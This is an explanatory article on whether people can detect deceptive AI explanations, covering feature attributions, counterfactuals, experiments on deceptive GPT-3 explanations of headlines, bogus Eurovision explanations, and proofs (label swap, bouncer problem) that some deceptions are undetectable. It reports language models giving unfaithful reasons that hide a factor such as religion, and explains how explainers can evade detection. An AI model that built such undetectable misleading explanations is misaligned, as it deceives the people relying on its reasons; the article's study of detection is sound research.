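# Can people detect a deceptive AI explanation without knowledge of the domain or the system?

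## What is a deceptive explanation, and what does it take to detect one?

Banks, insurers and employers use machine-learning models to score applicants, and many people ask questions of chatbots built on such models. A modern model can hold millions of interlinked variables, so neither its owner nor the person being scored can tell why it produced a result just by inspecting it. Explainable AI (XAI), a branch of computer science, develops methods for presenting a model's behaviour in a form people can follow, such as a list of scores, a suggested change or a paragraph of prose. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) points to Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which under certain circumstances gives a refused loan applicant the right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

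A right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation misleads. Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year applies for a loan. The bank's model refuses her, and the bank sends a letter giving her low income as the reason. Her income did count against her, but the model also used her religion, which the law forbids, and the letter omits this. The bank is the explainer, the party that supplies the explanation. When a chatbot answers, the AI model itself can be the explainer. The applicant is the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. The refusal in the letter is the reported decision, which may differ from the one the model computed.

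### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to the decision. SHAP is one of the most widely used methods for producing one. An honest attribution for the refused applicant might give income a score of 0.4, religion 0.3 and account balance 0, where a positive score counts towards refusal.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received an offer at £45,000. They also noted that a single decision usually has several counterfactuals. In the loan example, a change of religion might also have been enough, and a bank that mentioned only the £45,000 would have said nothing false.

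The last form is free text, a paragraph of reasons such as a clerk or a language model writes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications, changing one attribute at a time. One pair of applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one applicant, describing the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Over the whole set, applicants with a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and where changing the religion changed the decision, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion.

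### What the explainer can falsify

An explainer can tamper with the decision, with the reasons, or with both. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2022, arrange the possibilities in a two-by-two table. Applied to the loan, it looks like this:

| | The bank reports the model's own decision | The bank reports a different decision |
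|---|---|---|
| **The explanation fits the model** | The model refused. The letter reports a refusal and names income and religion. | The model approved. An employee reports a refusal and cites the features that do count towards refusal in the model. |
| **The explanation does not fit the model** | The model refused. The letter reports a refusal and names income only. | The model approved. An employee reports a refusal and invents the reasons. |

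The applicant's letter belongs in the lower left cell. The upper right cell is odder because its explanation correctly describes the factors in the model that favor refusal, even though the model did not refuse. Schneider and colleagues describe a bank employee who alters the decision out of dislike for an applicant, turning her down and blaming the AI. Someone might alter only the explanation to hide the use of race or gender, or to keep competitors from reconstructing the model.

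They also measure explanation fidelity, which is how closely a falsified attribution matches the one a trusted method would give, though they concede that the trusted method may itself be imperfect. They divide the size of the difference between the two lists of scores by the size of the trusted list, then subtract the result from 1. In the loan case, the trusted scores are 0.4 for income and 0.3 for religion, so using Euclidean length, the trusted list has size √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. The bank's version sets religion to 0, a difference of 0.3, so fidelity is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Their other measure, decision fidelity, is whether someone could work out the decision from the input and the explanation. An explanation can score well on this measure and still omit much of what produced the decision. The bank's letter may do so, because a low income is enough to make a refusal predictable.

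### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what led the system to its decision, and plausible if it seems right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful or true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two, and warned that the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score.

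They go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. To show that a helpful explanation can mislead, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, but users would soon do better with them than without them, because highlighted punctuation would signal an error.

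According to *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), plausibility also depends on the user's knowledge and biases, so the same letter may satisfy an applicant and puzzle a loan officer. Faithfulness does not vary with the reader, but even specialists find it hard to establish. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can differ between tasks or models.

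### What the explainee may come to believe

An explanation can leave its reader with a false belief about the correct answer. For example, when the applicant asks a chatbot why she was refused, it might falsely reply that no lender may offer such a loan on an income below £45,000. An explanation can also give her a false belief about the system's reasons, such as that the model used only income. And she may wrongly believe that nothing relevant is missing, even if every sentence is true.

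These require different evidence. A reader could disprove the chatbot's claim with a book on lending rules, but the book would not show which features the bank's model used. The missing fact is the hardest to find because the explanation contains no statement about it to check.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, make similar distinctions for language models. They separate claims about the world from claims about the model's own reasoning, and fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on misleading truths. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore mostly evidence about invented content, and much weaker evidence about a letter like the applicant's, whose one stated reason is real.

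### Error, simplification and intent

An explanation can be misleading without being deceptive. Günther and colleagues describe a bank that advises an applicant with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She would be right if the bank used a simple model. With a complicated one, such as a random forest (which combines many decision trees), either assumption can be wrong even though the counterfactual is formally correct. She can't tell which kind of model the bank uses, so the advice can mislead her even if nobody at the bank intended it to.

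Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a traditional definition that requires an intention to cause a false belief. Many defenders of this definition use "mislead" as the broader term that also covers accidents. Other philosophers accept that a person can deceive inadvertently. The traditional definition also requires that someone end up with a false belief. This makes it a poor fit for studying detection, because an explanation that a reader saw through at once would not count as having deceived them.

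AI researchers now have the same dispute. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) looks for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users while the system optimizes for something other than truth, and does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. Shi and colleagues follow that approach and count even an invented citation as "behavioral" deception. The annotation rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), by contrast, exclude ordinary factual and reasoning errors.

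A workable middle position is that an explanation is deceptive when a person or a process built or selected it so that its recipient forms a false belief. A bank that strikes religion from the letter to avoid a lawsuit meets this condition. So does a training process that keeps rewarding a model for giving false reasons that users find convincing. A clerk who misreads the file does not, and neither does a programmer whose attribution method has a bug. Under this definition, conscious intent to deceive is sufficient but not necessary.

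It is harder to say whether a simplified explanation is deceptive. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which is why they want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree instead of as pass or fail. A letter that gives the two main reasons out of twenty, and calls them the main reasons, is a summary. A letter with the same wording is deceptive if the bank chose those two to hide that the third is religion. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge a grey area in which one reader will call an explanation deceptive and another will call it merely inaccurate or simplified.

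This limits what any detector can conclude from wording. Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that falsely claims strong clinical evidence for a supplement. The chatbot may lack the facts, echo what the user seems to believe, or serve an objective such as keeping the user engaged, but the sentence is the same in each case. Two recent evaluation schemes for AI systems therefore do not assess intent. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares what an AI agent tells its user with the record of what the agent did. It counts silence as concealment only if the agent knew the withheld fact, the fact mattered, and withholding it left the user with a false understanding. *ASSERT* (2026) compares a chatbot's claims with documents and facts that the auditors designate as the truth. Both schemes depend on a record that the loan applicant does not have.

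### What a detector has to work with

She does have the text of the explanation and her general reasoning, meaning her command of the language, logic and simple arithmetic. If she reads in the letter that her income was too low and, two lines later, that income played no part, she can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything else.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the subject. In lending, it includes knowing what incomes usually support a loan of a given size and which borrowers tend to repay. Query access is the ability to submit chosen inputs and see the decisions, without seeing inside the system. For example, someone could submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's religion. System knowledge is knowledge of the model itself, from its design or training data up to its code and weights. A bank's own engineer has system knowledge, but a mortgage broker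 with thirty years of experience usually does not.

Detecting deception "from the explanation alone" means using only the explanation, the decision reported with it, the explainee's own input and general reasoning. The input is included because the applicant filled in the form herself and can notice if the letter gets her salary wrong. The definition excludes facts about lending and further queries to the model. It also excludes other applicants' letters because, although comparing them requires no expertise in loans or software, they provide more evidence than one explanation.

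Having no domain knowledge is a strict condition, because even knowing what a label means counts as domain knowledge. Schneider and colleagues give the example of an explainer that always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, with reasons to match. Nobody could catch this without knowing what the animals are. They also prove that some false reports of this kind escape every detector that lacks such knowledge. Real readers always have some domain knowledge. An applicant knows something about money, so when she catches a false letter, it can take some care to tell whether she relied on the text or on her experience.

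### Hits, false alarms and the reader who trusts nobody

A detector can miss a deceptive explanation or flag an honest one. Youden's J accounts for both errors. It is the share of deceptive explanations flagged minus the share of honest explanations flagged, or equivalently 1 minus the sum of the two error rates.

If a reader sees 100 deceptive letters and 100 honest ones, and flags 60 of the deceptive letters and 45 of the honest ones, her miss rate is 40%, her false-alarm rate is 45%, and J = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. A perfect detector scores 1. A negative value means the reader flags honest letters more often than deceptive ones, which could happen if the deceptive ones were better written. When the two kinds are equally common, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, which is 57.5% here, compared with 50% for guessing.

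A statistically significant difference between honest and deceptive cases can still be very small. Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed each 25 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, with an explanation supporting each label. Some labels were the model's own and others were switched. Participants rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 5. Among the 140 whose answers passed the quality checks, the average rating was 3.74 for the model's own labels and 3.58 for the switched ones, a significant difference (p = 0.008) but less than a fifth of a point. J can't be calculated from these averages because it requires a cut-off below which a rating counts as a flag. On average, though, participants agreed with the false labels, even though anyone who can read a review can check its label.

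A reader who distrusts everything flags all 100 deceptive letters, which a careful reader is unlikely to do, but she also flags all 100 honest ones, so her J is 1 − 1 = 0. A reader who trusts everything also scores 0, as does one who tosses a coin. Becoming more suspicious can also leave J unchanged. If a warning about dishonest banks moves a reader from flagging 30% of deceptive letters and 15% of honest ones to flagging 60% and 45%, she catches twice as many deceptions, but her J stays at 0.15.

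Accuracy can hide this. If 90 of 100 letters are deceptive, the reader who distrusts everything is right 90% of the time without reading any. The test is how much a reader's flag raises the probability that a letter is deceptive. If only 10 of 100 letters are deceptive, a flag from the reader with 60% hits and 45% false alarms raises that probability from 10% to about 13%, while a flag from the reader who distrusts everything leaves it at 10%.

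## What can a reader check in the text of a single explanation?

The refused applicant can make five checks using only the bank's letter, the form she filled in and general reasoning. For each check, it is easy to invent a letter that fails and about as easy to invent a deceptive letter that passes.

| Check | A letter that fails | A deceptive letter that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it concern this case? | "Your income of £13,000 is too low." She declared £30,000. | "Your income of £30,000 is too low." The model also used her religion. |
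| Does it fit the reported decision? | The bank refuses the loan and writes that she meets every requirement for it. | An employee turns down an application that the model approved, and lists the features that counted against it. |
| Is it free of contradiction? | "Your savings were too small. We did not take savings into account." | "We took only your income into account." |
| Does it avoid going in a circle? | "We refused the loan because your application did not qualify for approval." | "We refused the loan because you have been in your job for under two years." The model never used length of employment. |
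| Does the conclusion follow? | "You moved house last year, so your income is too low." | "We refuse all requests above four times income, and you asked for five times yours." The bank has no such rule. |

### Fit with the case and the decision

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) formalizes the first two checks. An explanation is "apropos" if it corresponds to the applicant's input, and "consequent" if it is compatible with the decision. In the paper's example of an explanation that is not consequent, a nightclub bouncer explains why you may come in but keeps the door locked.

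They assume that any user can make both checks. A real applicant can make them only for facts she supplied or already knows. If the bank writes that a credit agency gave her a score of 480, she can't confirm or refute it from her form.

A letter that fails either check is faulty, and she should complain. But giving her income as £13,000 instead of £30,000 looks more like a clerical error than deception, since a bank that wanted to deceive her would have good reason to copy her income correctly.

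If a really explains y, then a should also lead to y in every other case where it holds, so anyone else with an income of £30,000 should be refused the same request. She cannot check this condition because her letter covers only one case. Le Merrer and Trédan use this gap to prove that a provider can always construct a false explanation that is both apropos and consequent.

### Contradictions, circles and gaps in the logic

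A real contradiction is strong evidence that something is wrong, because the two statements cannot both be true. Apparent contradictions are more common and are weaker evidence. "Your income meets our minimum" and "your income is too low" sound incompatible, but they can both be true if the bank has one minimum for all loans and a higher one for large loans. A deceiver can avoid contradictions by writing less, since a single false sentence has no other sentence to conflict with.

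A circular explanation repeats the decision in other words. The circular letter in the table contains no false statement, and a lazy but honest bank might send it to everyone it refuses. Checking for circularity therefore identifies letters that explain nothing, but it usually misses deceptive letters, which tend to give a definite reason because they are meant to make the reader believe something.

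To check whether the conclusion follows, the applicant supposes that every stated reason is true and asks whether the decision could still have gone the other way. If it could, the explanation is logically invalid. The invented rule about four times income passes this test because the lie is in one of the reasons, and validity concerns only the link between the reasons and the conclusion. Applied strictly, the test would also flag a large share of the honest explanations a bank could give. For example, "Your income was low, and this counted against you" may accurately describe how a model that weighs twenty features treated the application, but a low income does not by itself guarantee a refusal.

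### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people read such explanations and nobody prompts them to check anything. They recruited 589 Americans online and showed each 20 news headlines, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their rating. About half the feedback was deceptive, meaning it called a true headline false or a false one true. Of the participants, 289 saw only a label as feedback, and the other 300 also saw an explanation.

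GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the explanations by completing both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for each headline. Each of the 28 headlines in the final set therefore had one honest and one deceptive explanation. Both kinds are about the news rather than how the AI reached its label, so the experiment concerns false beliefs about the world.

The average final ratings below come from adding up the coefficients in the published regression.

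| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points compared with an honest label, and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding explanations increased these effects to 1.03 and 1.41. (The paper's larger figures for true headlines, −1.72 and −0.72, are interaction terms. Each must be added to the corresponding effect for false headlines to get the effect for true ones.) Readers still believed true headlines slightly more than false ones after deceptive labels, but believed the false ones more after deceptive explanations.

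Even so, readers' average belief in false headlines with a deceptive explanation was 2.64, below the midpoint of the scale. Their belief had risen considerably, but on average they still didn't believe the headlines. Youden's J also can't be calculated from this experiment, because Danry and colleagues measured belief in the headlines and didn't ask readers which explanations were deceptive.

The best-known claim of the paper is that deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones. Honest explanations moved ratings by an average of 0.39 points on false headlines and 0.54 on true ones, while deceptive explanations moved them by 0.68 and 0.94. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, which measures the size of a change regardless of its direction. A reader who already thinks a false headline is probably false can move her rating only a little further when an honest explanation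 agrees with her, but much further when a deceptive one disagrees. Part of the difference may therefore come from readers' initial ratings rather than from lies being better written or more interesting than truths.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, also covers a second group, who rated trivia statements such as "The black box in a plane is black". The two groups together had 1,192 participants, who gave 23,840 ratings. On trivia, deceptive labels substantially raised belief in false statements, by 1.19 points, but adding explanations had no significant further effect. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and need no further persuasion. Deceptive explanations were therefore more persuasive than deceptive labels alone for only one of the two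 kinds of material tested.

### Whether bad logic gives the deception away

The researchers split each explanation into premises and a conclusion and judged whether the label followed from the premises. One pair shows that validity is a poor guide to honesty. For a true headline about President Biden visiting American troops in Poland, the honest explanation was that Biden had been in Poland in March. This explanation is invalid because he could have been there without visiting any troops. The deceptive explanation was that he had never visited troops in Poland, only troops in Germany. That claim is false, but the explanation is valid because the headline would have to be wrong if the claim were true.

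Invalid logic weakened deception about false headlines. Valid deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.92 points compared with valid honest ones. When both explanations were invalid, the rise was 0.57 points, a significant difference of 0.35 (p = 0.02). These coefficients imply that more than half of the effect remained, although Danry and colleagues conclude that invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines have no effect. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines or trivia. It is also unclear which data produced the result. According to the text, this analysis covers only people who saw explanations, who gave 6,000 ratings, but the table lists all 11,780.

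Rejecting every invalid explanation would not have helped a reader detect deception in this experiment. The researchers deliberately made about half of the deceptive headline explanations invalid and about half of the honest ones too, so J for this check is close to zero. Because they chose these proportions, we can't use them to estimate how often invalid logic and deception occur together outside the laboratory. Better logic may make a person harder to persuade with bad arguments without helping her tell who is lying.

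In a later analysis, Danry and colleagues used GPT-4 to estimate how strongly the public would think each deceptive explanation supported its label. Explanations with high scores changed beliefs considerably more. Estimates of how true their premises would seem had no significant effect. These estimates are a poor substitute for asking people, but the result suggests that readers respond to whether a reason seems relevant to the conclusion, which is a looser test than validity.

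### Careful thinkers and confident ones

After the headlines, participants answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to measure whether people stop and think. Their scores made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback swayed them, with or without explanations. However, three questions measure reflective thinking only roughly, and this analysis was exploratory, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

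People who trusted the AI more gave more weight to deceptive labels, and adding an explanation barely changed this relationship.

In the study by Danry and colleagues, participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were slightly less inclined to believe false headlines when the AI gave only a deceptive label, but this difference practically disappeared when it gave a deceptive explanation. With the bare label, a person one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed false headlines 0.16 points less than the average person. With the explanation, the difference was 0.05 points. Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more inclined to believe false headlines when the AI gave deceptive explanations. However, the coefficient behind this claim (0.18, p = 0.02) is again an interaction, so it must be added to the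 other relevant terms to show how these people compared with the average person.

The researchers favour overconfidence as the cause, but the order of the questions could also be responsible. Participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, and people who have just read a convincing paragraph on a subject may feel they know more about it. The experiment did not identify participants with real expertise, so we can't conclude much about them in either case.

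### The smaller study of 2022

The same group had reached a milder conclusion three years earlier. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing as honest*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) collected 1,792 judgements from 128 people on 14 headlines, again with explanations by GPT-3. They scored each judgement by how close it came to the truth.

Before any explanation, accuracy was 53.1% on true headlines and 62.7% on false ones. Honest explanations raised it to 83.9% and 79.3%, while deceptive explanations lowered it to 41.7% and 25.8%. On average across true and false headlines, accuracy rose about 24 points with honest explanations and fell about 24 with deceptive ones, which fits the paper's title. However, the researchers inferred from the drop in accuracy that the two kinds of explanation were equally convincing, and did not directly test whether the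 effects were equal.

In this study, how much an explanation shifted accuracy depended more on which side it took than on whether it was honest. Explanations arguing that a headline was true shifted accuracy by 31 points when they were honest and 37 when they were deceptive. Explanations arguing that a headline was false shifted it by 17 and 11 points, respectively. The larger experiment did not repeat this pattern, because the biggest changes there came from deceptive explanations that called true headlines false.

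The disagreement between "just as convincing" and "more convincing" is smaller than the titles suggest. The two studies used different headlines and measures, and the "more convincing" claim depends on the measure that is sensitive to readers' starting points. Readers in neither study discounted the deceptive explanations enough to protect themselves, as they would have if they had been good at noticing them.

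The 2022 study also varied whether participants believed the explanations came from a human fact-checker or an AI. Participants were 56.1% accurate when they believed the source was human and 57.6% accurate when they believed it was an AI, a difference well within chance. They trusted the two sources almost equally.

### Empty and invented reasons

An explanation that conveys no information, such as the circular letter in the table, is called placebic, by analogy with a placebo. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues. Danry and colleagues summarize it as showing that people complied more readily with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI systems in 2019 and found, according to *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), that placebic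 explanations could affect trust about as much as real ones. Spotting a circular explanation takes no expertise, so if these results hold, many people do not check whether an explanation is circular.

Spillner and colleagues then tested what they call bogus explanations, which have content but no connection with any model. Each of 80 participants guessed whether ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, using the artist, the country, the lyrics and a 20-second clip. They then saw predictions supposedly made by an AI trained on artist names, countries and lyrics, and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers chose the predictions so that half were wrong. Half of the participants also saw reasons that ChatGPT had based on a line of the lyrics the researchers picked at random.

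The explanations did little to persuade participants, who switched to the AI's answer about 8% of the time in both groups when it disagreed with them. Ten people switched at least once without explanations, and seven did with them. The results on headlines look very different, but the tasks differed too. Readers rating headlines could move a slider slightly towards the AI's answer, whereas these participants had to either keep or reverse their choice between first and last. They had also heard the song for themselves.

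They resisted the predictions but did not recognize that the explanations were bogus. Some explanations mentioned things the AI could not have known from its supposed data. One cited a singer's "emotive delivery" and the song's upbeat tempo, though the AI had no access to the music. Of the 23 people who answered questions about the explanations, none pointed this out, and only two called the explanations implausible. One noticed that individually plausible explanations contradicted each other. On a questionnaire scored from −2 to 2, the group with bogus explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI than the group without (medians of −0.22 and −0.55). However, only 31 people completed the questionnaire, and the study found no significant differences.

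The missed clue resembles a failure of the first check, such as the bank writing that the applicant seemed nervous at an interview that never took place. It was somewhat harder to spot because people had to remember what data the AI was supposed to have, a small piece of system knowledge that the researchers had given everyone at the start.

### Wording as a clue

If honest and deceptive explanations read differently, an applicant could ignore the logic and judge a letter by its style, perhaps suspecting one that is unusually long or too emotional. Danry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their honest and deceptive explanations in word count, sentiment, grade level (how many years of schooling a text demands) or subjectivity. With 28 explanations of each kind, they could have missed a small difference. They had also selected the explanations that stayed closest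 to the headline and repeated the fewest words, so participants never saw some of the clumsy writing that might have served as a clue. A bank that reviews its letters before sending them makes a similar selection.

Danry and colleagues found that when a deceptive explanation called a true headline false, it persuaded people less if it was longer and slightly more if it was easier to read. Length had no such effect on false headlines. The honest explanations were just as long and as easy to read as the deceptive ones, so a reader can't use these features to tell them apart.

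### What a weak clue is worth

Suppose, though, that a phrase is more common in deceptive letters. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 letters are deceptive, and the phrase appears in 30% of the deceptive letters and 20% of the honest ones, so J is 0.10. A reader who flags every letter containing the phrase will flag 30 deceptive letters and 180 honest ones. Only 30 of her 210 flags, or about 14%, are correct. That is better than the 10% she would expect from flagging letters at random, but she also misses 70 deceptive letters.

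In a typical experiment, half of the texts are deceptive, so a flag based on the same phrase would be right much more often, 60% of the time. The phrase is no more informative than before, but there are fewer honest letters to flag by mistake.

A reader can combine several weak clues. If a second phrase has the same frequencies as the first and appears independently of it, a letter with both has a 20% probability of being deceptive. A third such phrase raises this to about 27%. But clues in one text are rarely independent. A text with long sentences is probably also hard to read, so counting both as separate clues would exaggerate the evidence.

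If 10% of letters are deceptive, a clue must be nine times as common in deceptive letters as in honest ones to make the odds of deception even. Differences in style are unlikely to be that large, but a plain contradiction might be a strong enough clue. In another invented example, 2% of deceptive letters and 0.1% of honest ones contradict themselves. Among 10,000 letters, 20 deceptive ones and 9 honest ones would then contain a contradiction, so a contradictory letter would have a 69% chance of being deceptive. The applicant would be right to take the contradiction seriously, but this check would miss 980 of the 1,000 deceptive letters.

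## Why can some deceptive explanations not be told from honest ones?

Researchers have proved that some deceptions are impossible to detect from the explanation alone, because an honest explainer would have produced exactly the same explanation. This is true even for a sharper reader, who might have caught what the participants in these experiments missed, perhaps through carelessness.

A detector is any rule for deciding whether to flag an explanation, such as a checklist, a hunch or a computer program. If an honest bank and a deceptive one send the same applicant the same letter, the rule has the same input both times, so it must either flag both letters, including the honest one, or flag neither and miss the deception.

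### How the evidence limits a detector

Honest and deceptive letters usually overlap without being identical. Suppose that every refusal letter gives one of three reasons, with these invented frequencies:

| Reason given | Deceptive letters | Honest letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Savings | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Time in job | 10% | 20% | −10 points |

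The total variation distance (TV) between two such distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here the difference is largest for the event that a letter cites income, which has a probability of 0.7 among deceptive letters and 0.5 among honest ones, so TV = 0.2. Half the sum of the absolute differences is also (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no letter could come from both.

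Youden's J can never exceed this distance. Let p(x) be the probability of letter x among deceptive letters, q(x) its probability among honest ones, and d(x) the probability that the detector flags it. J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is then

J = Σ d(x)p(x) − Σ d(x)q(x) = Σ d(x)[p(x) − q(x)].

Since d(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest, and equals TV, when the detector flags every letter that is more common among deceptive letters than honest ones, and no others. In the example, the best rule is to flag every letter that cites income. This catches 70% of the deceptive letters and wrongly flags 50% of the honest ones, so J = 0.2. If the two kinds of letter are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 60% here.

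The distance also limits what a reader can learn from a letter. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that a letter is deceptive by p(x)/q(x). If she starts at 10%, a letter citing income raises the probability to about 13%, and a letter citing savings lowers it to about 7%. When TV = 0, p(x) and q(x) are equal for every letter, so the probability stays at 10% whichever letter she reads.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, apply the same bound to software that monitors other programs for failures. They point out that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including records of normal runs. Likewise, x must include the applicant's form and anything else she consults. Thinking harder about the same evidence cannot increase the distance, though more evidence can.

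She also doesn't know how this particular bank writes when it is being honest. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, analyses the same problem for a university that suspects a student of submitting an AI-written essay but doesn't know how that student normally writes. If the university limits every honest student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, and one student's writing is within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, its detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays (0.01 + 0.05). An applicant who set the same 1% limit for every honest bank would also catch at most 6% of deceptive letters if some honest bank's letters were equally close to them.

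The distance can be large even when a detector does poorly, because the detector may have used the evidence badly. As Garland explains, a detector with accuracy a on equal numbers of both kinds shows only that TV is at least 2a − 1. This lower bound is 0.4 for an accuracy of 70% and zero for 50%. So when people in an experiment fail to notice deception, someone else might still be able to. Proving that nobody could requires describing an honest explainer who would give the same explanations.

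### A liar who swaps two labels

Schneider and colleagues do this for false decisions like those of the explainer who calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. The published proof uses one symbol for more than one model. With separate names, and with photographs as the input, it goes like this:

1. A model M has learned from correctly labelled photographs. It gives each photograph x the label 0 ("cat") or 1 ("dog").
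2. A liar runs M but always reports the opposite label, 1 − M(x). As the reason, he highlights the parts of the photograph that led M to its own answer.
3. Someone else swaps every label in the training data. A model N, identical to M except that the names of its two outputs have changed places, fits the swapped data exactly as well as M fitted the original. So N(x) = 1 − M(x), and N relies on the same parts of each photograph.
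4. The operator of N honestly reports N(x) and highlights the parts that led N to it.
5. For every photograph, the liar and the honest operator therefore report the same label with the same highlights. The distance between them is 0, and so is J for any detector.

The proof requires that a liar who changes M's label keep M's reasons for the original label. Suppose that pointed ears lead M to label a photograph "cat", while a long snout in the same photograph counts weakly towards "dog". If the liar reports a dog because of its pointed ears, his report matches that of the operator of N, a model in which pointed ears count towards "dog" and a long snout towards "cat". If he reports a dog because of its long snout, the reports don't match. Schneider and colleagues describe the liar as "using explanations for class dog", which could mean either report, but the proof requires the first. It therefore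 doesn't cover the bank employee who turns down an approved applicant and cites the features that really did count towards refusal.

More examples don't help, because the liar and the honest operator agree on every photograph and therefore on any collection of 10,000. If the total variation distance (TV) is above zero, however small, enough independent samples make reliable detection possible, as *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves. According to Garland, the number needed is on the order of 1/TV².

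Suppose the telltale phrase with a J of 0.10 appears in 30% of letters from deceptive banks and 20% of letters from honest ones. A reader with 100 independent letters from the same bank could flag the bank if the phrase appeared in at least 25 of them. She would catch about 89% of deceptive banks and wrongly flag about 13% of honest ones, so J would rise to about 0.75. More letters make a small difference like this easier to detect, but they don't help with the label swap, because it leaves the letters from honest and deceptive banks no different.

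Schneider and colleagues also suggest, without proving it, that a similar theorem might hold for false explanations, such as ones that reverse the sign of every score in a feature attribution. But the loan applicant's honest scores of 0.4 for income and 0.3 for religion would then become −0.4 and −0.3, so the bank would be claiming that both features counted towards approval of a loan it had refused. Anyone who knew what the signs meant could see that the explanation did not fit the decision.

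### The bouncer problem

The applicant is deceived in a more ordinary way. She really was refused, but the letter leaves out that her religion contributed to the decision. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that one decision and its explanation are never enough to tell whether this has happened.

They divide the features of an application into legitimate ones, such as income, and discriminatory ones, meaning any that the provider does not want to admit using. A classifier C is legitimate if changing only the discriminatory features never changes its decision. In symbols, with x_l for the legitimate features and x_d and x_d′ for any two versions of the discriminatory ones:

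C(x_l, x_d) = C(x_l, x_d′).

A lending model is legitimate if changing an applicant's religion would never change its decision. The bouncer problem is to work out whether a classifier is legitimate, using a given number of its decisions and their explanations.

One decision is not enough to tell a deceptive explanation from an honest one. Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant because of her religion. A second model could refuse everyone whose legitimate features exactly match hers and approve everyone else. It would also refuse her, but it would be legitimate because it ignores religion. An honest bank using the second model could send her a true explanation of it, and the discriminating bank could send her the same explanation, pretending to use that model. She can only check that the explanation matches her application and the decision, and it does in both cases, so she can't tell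 which bank wrote to her.

Le Merrer and Trédan concede that an explanation of this second model might amount to "because it is specifically you", which would look strange in a letter. But the model is only meant to show that at least one legitimate alternative always exists. A rule that refuses everyone who earns less than £35,000 would also refuse her without considering religion, and its explanation would look normal.

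Exactly half of all legitimate classifiers would refuse her. Every legitimate classifier has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and only one of the two refuses her. The opposite is also legitimate because it does not use religion either. For example, if the legitimate features are the answers to three yes-or-no questions, there are 2³ = 8 possible profiles and 2⁸ = 256 legitimate classifiers, of which 128 refuse her.

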